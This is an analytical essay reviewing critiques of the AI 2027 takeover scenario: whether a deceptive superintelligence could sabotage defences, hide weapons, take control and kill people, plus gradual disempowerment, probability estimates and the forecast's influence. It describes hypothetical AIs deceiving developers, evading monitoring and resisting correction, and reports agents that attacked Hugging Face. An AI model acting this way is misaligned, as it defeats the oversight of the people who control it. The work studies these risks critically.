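Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly rival could foil any particular attack, but doesn't expect such a rival to exist, because power would have become too concentrated and a company that took the time to align its AI would probably fall more than three months behind the leader. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that all the best AIs in the story belong to one coalition, so people would have to ask that coalition to build their defences, and it could build bad ones.

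Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might progress, was not convinced, because if it takes years to build the physical means for a takeover, a friendly AI six months behind should still have time to help. He also thought people could catch an AI that held back on defensive research. Human experts could list the 50 most promising ideas, compare their list with the AI's, and treat a good idea the AI had missed as a warning.

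Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could also list the best ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and that he expects the company is doing few of them, yet this hasn't persuaded the public that it has bad intentions. Similarly, OpenBrain's AI could fund many impressive defence projects and leave out those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden responded that employees who agreed among themselves would have much more influence over their own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded this, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few junior staff who didn't.

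The strength of Buterin's objection therefore depends on whether anyone with authority is suspicious while people still control the AIs' work. Someone who is suspicious can test the AI and start on defences. Otherwise, people will probably get whatever defences the AI prefers. Early work also matters because an AI can't sabotage protection that people installed before it existed, and both men agree that people would have more time to install it if superintelligence arrived later.

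Kokotajlo also conceded that he suspects the killing would be "a lot less... clean" in reality, perhaps more like a messy war, and says that the team were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He still thinks humanity's prospects would be grim once its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence. He thus defends the takeover but leaves open the possibility that many people would survive.

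### Supply chains and secrecy

Kaveh (2026) complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that takeover stories spend tens of thousands of words on how a misaligned superintelligence arises, then cover the extinction in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that such an AI is possible but thinks the stories treat the physical world as if it were a computer to be hacked. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and he considers it impossible to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack unnoticed.

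Kaveh also objects to comparisons with chess. You can be sure that a much stronger chess player will beat you, even if you don't know how, because the rules are fixed and the pieces are already on the board. Somebody who wants a million drones has to mine, manufacture and move things, and any of those steps can fail for reasons that no amount of thinking would have revealed. Demski says that the AI's real plan would probably be better than any plan people can think of, which is the kind of reasoning Kaveh rejects. Demski's argument is a good reason not to relax after refuting one plan, but it doesn't show that a workable plan exists.

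Kaveh's point about the brevity of the extinction step is fair for *AI 2027*, which covers the killing in part of one paragraph. His point about hauling is weaker there, because the AI builds openly. Governments waive bureaucratic rules, investors put up trillions of dollars, and people help build the factories. Supply chains are a bigger problem for the AIs in Clymer's story and the Sable story, because those AIs have to prepare while people still run most of the economy.

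A harder objection to answer is that Consensus-1 would have to hide its weapons in a world full of people, some of whom already distrust it. The team could answer that AIs do the monitoring by then, and that a leak would come too late. Everyone in the story already knows that the AIs would win a fight. But even a few days' warning might let some people protect themselves, which matters if the claim is that nobody survives.

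### Would it choose to kill everyone?

An AI that is able to kill people doesn't necessarily have a reason to do it. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to human extinction. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its account of the extinction weak.

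Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion article, points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialized chips, technicians and long supply chains, so an AI that destroyed these would destroy itself. This is a good argument against an attack in 2027. In the race ending, however, the AI strikes only after robots can do nearly all of the work, although a few niche industries run by people still supply the robot economy in late 2029. The AI's dependence on people would give it a reason to wait, but that reason would disappear once it had replaced them.

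By 2030 the AI has little reason to fear people. It has captured their governments and media, and has little trouble getting permission to build where they live. Agent-5's purpose includes removing potential threats, and people might conceivably build a rival AI one day, but they would have to do it while a superintelligence watched them. The main remaining reason to remove people is the land they occupy.

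Sparing people would slow Consensus-1's expansion, because it would have to limit its pollution and leave them somewhere to live. But it reaches the rest of the solar system within five years, so the land people need is a small part of what it will eventually have. An AI with even a little concern for people might accept these limits, though one with none might still refuse. The team has conceded that some concern may well survive training, so the prediction that the AI kills people is much less secure than the prediction that they lose control of it.

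### Could it happen by 2030?

Malcolm Murray objects that the story moves too fast, given the inertia of the real world. Events so far give his objection some support. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, an essay from November 2026, distinguishes two predictions that people often conflate. It argues that those who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the growth and job losses expected to follow have not occurred on nearly the same scale. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind's founder, says this is because companies need time to work out how to reorganize around a new technology. He notes that people were predicting driverless taxis everywhere many years ago.

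The race ending avoids much of this inertia. Existing firms don't have to reorganize, because AIs plan new zones from scratch and the two governments treat the work like wartime production. The remaining limit is how fast machines can build more machines. The team point out that the world economy doubles about every twenty years, while a car factory makes its own weight in cars in under a year. They think a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about that fast, and better designs might eventually double in weeks, as some insect populations do.

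The growth figures in AI 2027 make its 2030 date look doubtful. AI 2027 describes growth as speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months. If the zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and output grows at that rate, they will make about 22 million during 2029, compared with the around 90 million cars and trucks the world makes each year. The zones also build factories and solar panels, but it is hard to see how an economy of that size could fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Growth would have to be much faster. The date of the killing depends on the growth rate because Consensus-1 attacks when it runs out of room.

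Even the slower rate is too fast for some people who expect superintelligence soon. One of them, the writer of the *FP!* newsletter, balks at the economy in *AI 2040*, which grows by an average of 100% a year through 2037. The robot zones in *AI 2027* grow at about that pace in 2028.

Forecasts of when such AI will arrive have moved closer to the scenario's dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027 on the current path. The scenario has one in August 2027. The same month, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He worries that people could lose control of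 AIs during rapid self-improvement, which could happen before AIs run the whole economy.

If these forecasts are right, people could lose control by 2030 even if robots spread slowly. The forecasts offer much less support for the claim that everyone will be dead by then, since an AI that still needs human workers has reason to keep them alive.

### Losing control without a coup

People might also lose control without any AI planning to take it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses two accounts of this kind from 2025. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AIs replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, AI-generated material fills the culture, and an efficient state run by AI stops needing its citizens to take part. As institutions stop depending on people, they slowly stop serving them. Kasirzadeh describes many smaller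 harms, such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance and economic disruption, which together weaken society until it collapses.

These accounts depend much less on reinforcement learning than AI 2027 does. No model has to seek power or deceive its developers. Companies' AIs could each do exactly what their company asks and together still leave most people with no influence. Training can, however, make this worse. Christiano points out that the less people understand a field, the more they will train AIs on results alone, as Magma does with Alex in Cotra's story.

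The remedies would also differ. OpenBrain might have been safe if it had read Agent-4's thoughts and trained a more honest successor. In the gradual accounts there may be no scheme to discover, so people would also need laws and institutions that keep them in charge when their work is no longer needed. Much of what happens in 2028 and 2029 in the race ending could happen without a scheme, with people giving up their jobs and then command of their weapons because AIs do better. If Agent-5 had no hidden goals, people might still lose control, but it would no longer have the motive for killing them that it has in the story.

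Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual accounts leave out society's response. In those accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies. He also argues that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a sudden break in social life before any superintelligence exists, just as customers can ruin a bank by withdrawing their money because they wrongly think it is failing. He calls this a "social singularity".

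Jedlička lists AI 2027 among the sudden takeovers rather than the gradual ones, but his objection also applies to the middle of the race ending. A year after the public backlash of October 2027, most of the opposition has gone. The team explains this by saying that Agent-5 is lovable and makes everyone richer. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes this kind of attachment, but it also includes reactance, the tendency to push back when something threatens one's freedom, and the story contains very little reactance after 2027.

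More resistance could change which models people build and when they put them in charge, though not what training does to a model's goals. A serious political fight in 2026 or early 2027 would come while the AIs were still too weak to take over and people could still read much of their reasoning. The fight could also backfire, because a government that feared unrest at home or a rival abroad might take over the leading company and rush its models into the military. That would give the AI in 2027 the military role that Agent-5 doesn't get until 2028.

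## How likely the whole story is, and what telling it does

A serious political fight, a slower robot economy or an AI that spares people would each make the race ending of *AI 2027* wrong. Hundreds of smaller departures would too, so the exact story is very unlikely even if every part of it is plausible. But a takeover could happen in many other ways, so someone can accept that low probability and still think the danger is serious.

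### Multiplying the steps

The takeover stories have five main steps, from training that gives the AI goals of its own to the takeover itself. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is the product of their separate chances. That is about 33% if each step has an 80% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and about 8% if each has a 60% chance.

| Chance of each step | All of five steps | All of eight steps |
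|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 26 billion |

Vivid details can make a story more believable, even though adding them can never make it more probable. In a famous experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically committed woman called Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the story more believable because it fit Linda's description.

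In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus cites the Linda problem, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. He then supposes that the scenario requires eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which he calls generous. Marcus says he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid than for the whole scenario to happen, since its chance is about one in 26 billion if the eight things are independent.

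Nearly all of that result comes from the 5%, which he doesn't justify separately for each condition. His calculation also treats a late step as a failed one. Marcus doubted, for example, that AI agents would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and he wrote that everything later in the story depended on this happening on time. AI's contribution to research did fall behind schedule, but the AI Futures Project considered its story delayed rather than stopped.

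### Why the product can be too low

The five steps aren't independent, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where AI is powerful and hard to control, and each step has a 90% chance, or in a safer world where each step has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives about an 8% chance of all five. The correct figure is about 30%, almost four times as high.

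The *AI 2027* team invited sceptics to bet against them. Most of the proposed bets depended on whether an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the team started looking for bets that didn't all depend on that question.

Steve Newman's criticism of the scenario shows how much the dependence matters. He argued that every part of AI research has to speed up enormously, so a single bottleneck would make the forecast wrong. If AI can't speed up 1% of the work, for example, research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster. Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best researchers at everything they do would remove all the human bottlenecks at once. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was a much stronger objection, since intelligence alone might not overcome it.

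One step can also make another less likely. If training gives an AI bad goals and it acts on them early, people are more likely to stop it, as OpenAI did for a while after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The correlation that matters most for a takeover is that the better an AI hides its goals, the less reason people see to intervene.

Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that people find moderate probabilities reasonable, so if someone splits a claim into many stages and slightly underestimates the probability of each, the product will be far too small. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 60%. If someone instead gives each stage a sensible-looking 85%, the result falls to about 20%.

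Multiplying the probabilities of a story's stages gives the right answer if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened. This is hard, because a forecaster has to imagine having already been surprised several times. If an AI has developed its own goals, fooled its developers and automated research, then people have been less careful than many of us would expect, and they may well go on to give it factories. On the other hand, a forecaster can leave out a stage that the story takes for granted. Buterin makes this kind of objection in *My response to AI 2027*, where he argues that the scenario quietly assumes the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences don't improve.

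There may also be several routes to the same outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes models in which a disaster requires several conditions together from models in which any one of them is enough. Its example of the first kind is Joseph Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI. If a takeover had five independent routes, each with the 8% chance calculated above, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 34%.

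This argument can also err in the other direction, by making the total too high. Someone who lists twenty routes and gives each a modest-looking 2% chance gets a total of 33%, but if the right figure was 0.2%, the total should have been 4%. The routes are also rarely independent. A rushed race and a gradual handover of the economy seem like separate routes, but if both require the AIs to have bad goals, a reliable way of training good ones would block both.

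### The exact story and takeover in general

The AI 2027 team doesn't think its scenario is likely to happen as written. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it roughly their mode, or single most likely version, rather than their median. The team's reply to an alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi shows why. In that scenario, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

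The team agreed that this could happen. Suppose a crash, a war over Taiwan and serious unrest each have a 30% chance. None of them is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.7³). A future with none of the three is still the most likely combination, even though its chance is only 34%, compared with 15% for a future with only the crash.

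Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the account of gradual disempowerment, bet the *AI 2027* team that its scenario would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. The team wins $800 if Kulveit is wrong and pays him $100 if he is right, so it should expect to profit if the new scenario has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing as well as the old one. The team member who announced the bet joked that they were giving money away to Kulveit, apparently because the team seemed likely to lose money even at those odds. The bet does not depend on whether AI eventually takes over.

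Some estimates of takeover itself are much higher. TBPN Digest's *AI-2027 scenario* (2025) attributes to the project an estimate of a 70% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The figure is second-hand and deserves little weight, particularly since the forecasters disagree among themselves about goals and dates. A catastrophe also needn't be a takeover, because a war or an engineered pandemic could kill huge numbers of people while humans remained in charge.

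The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those questions were about capability and the economy, not how likely the researchers thought a takeover was. A useful takeover survey would have to specify whether people lose control permanently, whether they survive, and by what year, since an expert's answer could reasonably vary a great deal with these details.

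Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AI takeover. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has yet reached its predicted date, and that an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines detected no difference between those of experts and non-experts. A forecaster's success in predicting benchmarks or chip exports is some evidence of good judgement, but I would treat a single number for the chance of takeover as somebody's opinion rather than a measurement.

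### What readers have made of it

The *AI 2027* team chose to display on its website an endorsement from Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, who highly recommends reading the scenario. Bengio says that nobody has a crystal ball and that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. He doesn't say that he expects the story to come true.

Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, comes closest to endorsing the forecast itself. He praises its emphasis on AI improving AI and calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented", while he thinks the slowdown ending depends on wildly optimistic miracles. But he disagrees with many of its details. He expects several American companies to race without a clear leader and to release their advanced models instead of keeping them in-house.

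Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He complains that each new agent is more impressive than the last, but there is no explanation of how anyone builds it, and the scene shifts to the President and his advisers where one is due. He also thinks a team of forecasters should have considered AI's history of broken promises, such as the driverless cars that people in 2012 expected by 2017.

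Marcus's complaint about the missing explanations is fair for neuralese, where the team mostly narrate the breakthrough. His claim that they offer no serious analysis of alternatives is less fair, since the supplements give odds for rival kinds of goals and a spread of dates. He calls the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful. He also points out that only one of its three forecasts gives at least a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027, which readers of the main story could easily miss.

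One critic, who co-wrote the book *The AI Con*, is harsher. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she calls the scenario fan fiction passed off as science or policy advice, and a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers. But calling a forecast fiction describes its form. To show that the forecast is bad, a critic has to say which step fails and why.

### El Louadi's test against the record

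According to El Louadi, *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book depend on the same sequence, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. He checks each step against the record of 2023–2025. He finds no AI that kept improving itself without people, and no model that had proposed and deployed a new architecture of its own. Human researchers came up with every major advance of the period.

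Two of El Louadi's graphs, meant to show that progress is smooth and increasingly expensive, are not good evidence against the scenario. The first shows no sudden acceleration, but he explains that he calculated its line from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law. A line calculated this way would look smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

The second graph shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score, so later models couldn't gain another 16 points however much they improved.

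El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. This counts against anyone who expected an explosion before November 2025, when he wrote, but *AI 2027* doesn't predict one by then. In its scenario, AI gives research only a modest boost in early 2026. A better test would be whether research speeds up once AI does nearly all the coding.

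He also thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already visible, including job losses and the concentration of computing power in four companies. He fears such talk helps those companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe. He may be right about the politics, but a warning can distract people whether or not it is true. *AI 2027* also gives more space to concentrated power than his criticism suggests, since even its hopeful ending leaves a small committee in control.

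### Does a concrete story help people think?

AI 2027 defends its specific dates and numbers on the grounds that vague claims about the future are hard to dispute. Writing a detailed story makes its writers notice questions they had overlooked, and readers can later check who was right. AI 2027 compares writing the scenario to the American military simulating a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even though no real war would match the simulation.

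Some of the responses support this. The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing when people lock its shared memory, since it runs the company's cybersecurity and should anticipate this. He could not have raised that objection to the general claim that a misaligned AI might resist control. Kokotajlo called it a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before it could react, but acknowledged that the objection could count against the slowdown ending.

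The team also predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll taken before the leak in the story. They defended this figure by noting that climate change had just scored 1%. They could later count their forecast of public concern about AI as a large error only because they had committed to a number.

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, is less convinced. She discussed the scenario with Jessica on the Reboot podcast, in the episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang found it hard to connect specific claims in the story to the research behind them, or to tell which ones the team would stand by. She says the team advertises its skill at forecasting and then says it isn't attached to this scenario. Jessica adds that if an event didn't happen in the predicted month, defenders could say that the general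 trend had held.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts as military planners use scenarios, by asking whether a future is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. They also want forecasters to estimate how the odds would change under different decisions. An official who knows only that the chance of disaster is 20% can't judge whether a treaty would reduce that chance to 5% or leave it unchanged. *AI 2027* makes one such comparison, when the committee votes, but it gives no odds for what follows either choice.

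### Who read it

The team says almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and it also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Marcus reports that Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read the scenario. Marcus's later post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, says that when Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry because he felt he had been misled.

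Marcus also claims that America has built its national policy around the idea of imminent AGI. He bases this partly on his impression that the White House takes its cues from podcasts that promoted the scenario. People near the top of the American government probably knew about *AI 2027*, but it is much harder to show that it changed any of their decisions.

Krishnan's reaction also shows how people who aren't forecasters can misread a forecast. The team's median forecasts had always been later than 2027, but the year was in the title, and an official who took it as a promise would naturally feel cheated when the dates moved. Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but within months Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts earlier again.

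### Can a story about a race encourage one?

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they do not want to bring about the scenario they describe. Marcus believes them but thinks the scenario speeds up the race anyway. He argues that it helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by making AGI seem close, and that its story of rivalry between the US and China strengthens the people in both countries who want to spend more and worry less about safety.

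The first effect is probably small. Before *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years, and investors were listening to them. The second effect seems more serious, although Marcus is wrong that the scenario never considers cooperation with China. In the race ending, China offers large concessions for a treaty, and the Americans reject the offer.

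How readers respond probably depends on which steps of the story they believe. Those who believe that superintelligence is near and that nobody knows how to control it have a strong reason to slow AI development. Those who believe only the first have a reason to race, since the story makes a lead of a few months look decisive. Graphs of computing power and test scores are easier to grasp than an argument about how training changes the meaning of "honest", so the scenario may convince some readers that AI will advance quickly but not that it will be dangerous.

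Huang mainly objects that the scenario makes the future look like something that happens to people, when many of its readers are in a position to change it. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging. She also dislikes that the outcome depends on a 6–4 vote, with institutions and international coordination playing little part.

Kokotajlo replied to her online. As Huang recounts it, he didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted the scenario would have that much influence. He planned to publish recommendations later because he thought people would understand them better after seeing where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought he underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together. The recommendations,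 *AI 2040*, came out fifteen months after the scenario, when many people had already read it.

Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law as a prediction that helped to bring itself about. It began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving, then became a target because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Forecasts of AGI could work the same way if companies start treating a rival's expected date as their own deadline. But a shared date can also help people coordinate safety research and regulation, so the effect depends on who adopts it.

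### Stories that AIs read

Scenario forecasts can also end up in the text that companies use to train language models. A model that has read many stories about scheming AIs might learn that this is how AIs behave. The AI 2027 team take the possibility seriously. A pretrained model imitates the author its prompt describes, so a description of an AI assistant may lead it to draw on everything it has read about AIs. The team think this explains why ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in real models' behaviour.

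This wouldn't by itself produce Agent-4, whose training on tasks starts from a helpful assistant. Stories about bad AIs would matter most if they influenced what that assistant became as training changed its original character. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, add stories about treacherous AIs for one and trustworthy AIs for the other, and then give both the same RL training. If the copies still behaved differently afterwards, the choice of stories would matter for safety; if not, the tasks and how they are scored would matter more.

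Companies could leave such stories out of the training data, much as OpenBrain removes some dangerous material from Agent-3's training data. But an agent with internet access can read them later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had read the paper describing their test. Keeping accounts of AI misbehaviour away from every model would mean keeping them off the open internet, where people trying to prevent such misbehaviour need to read them.
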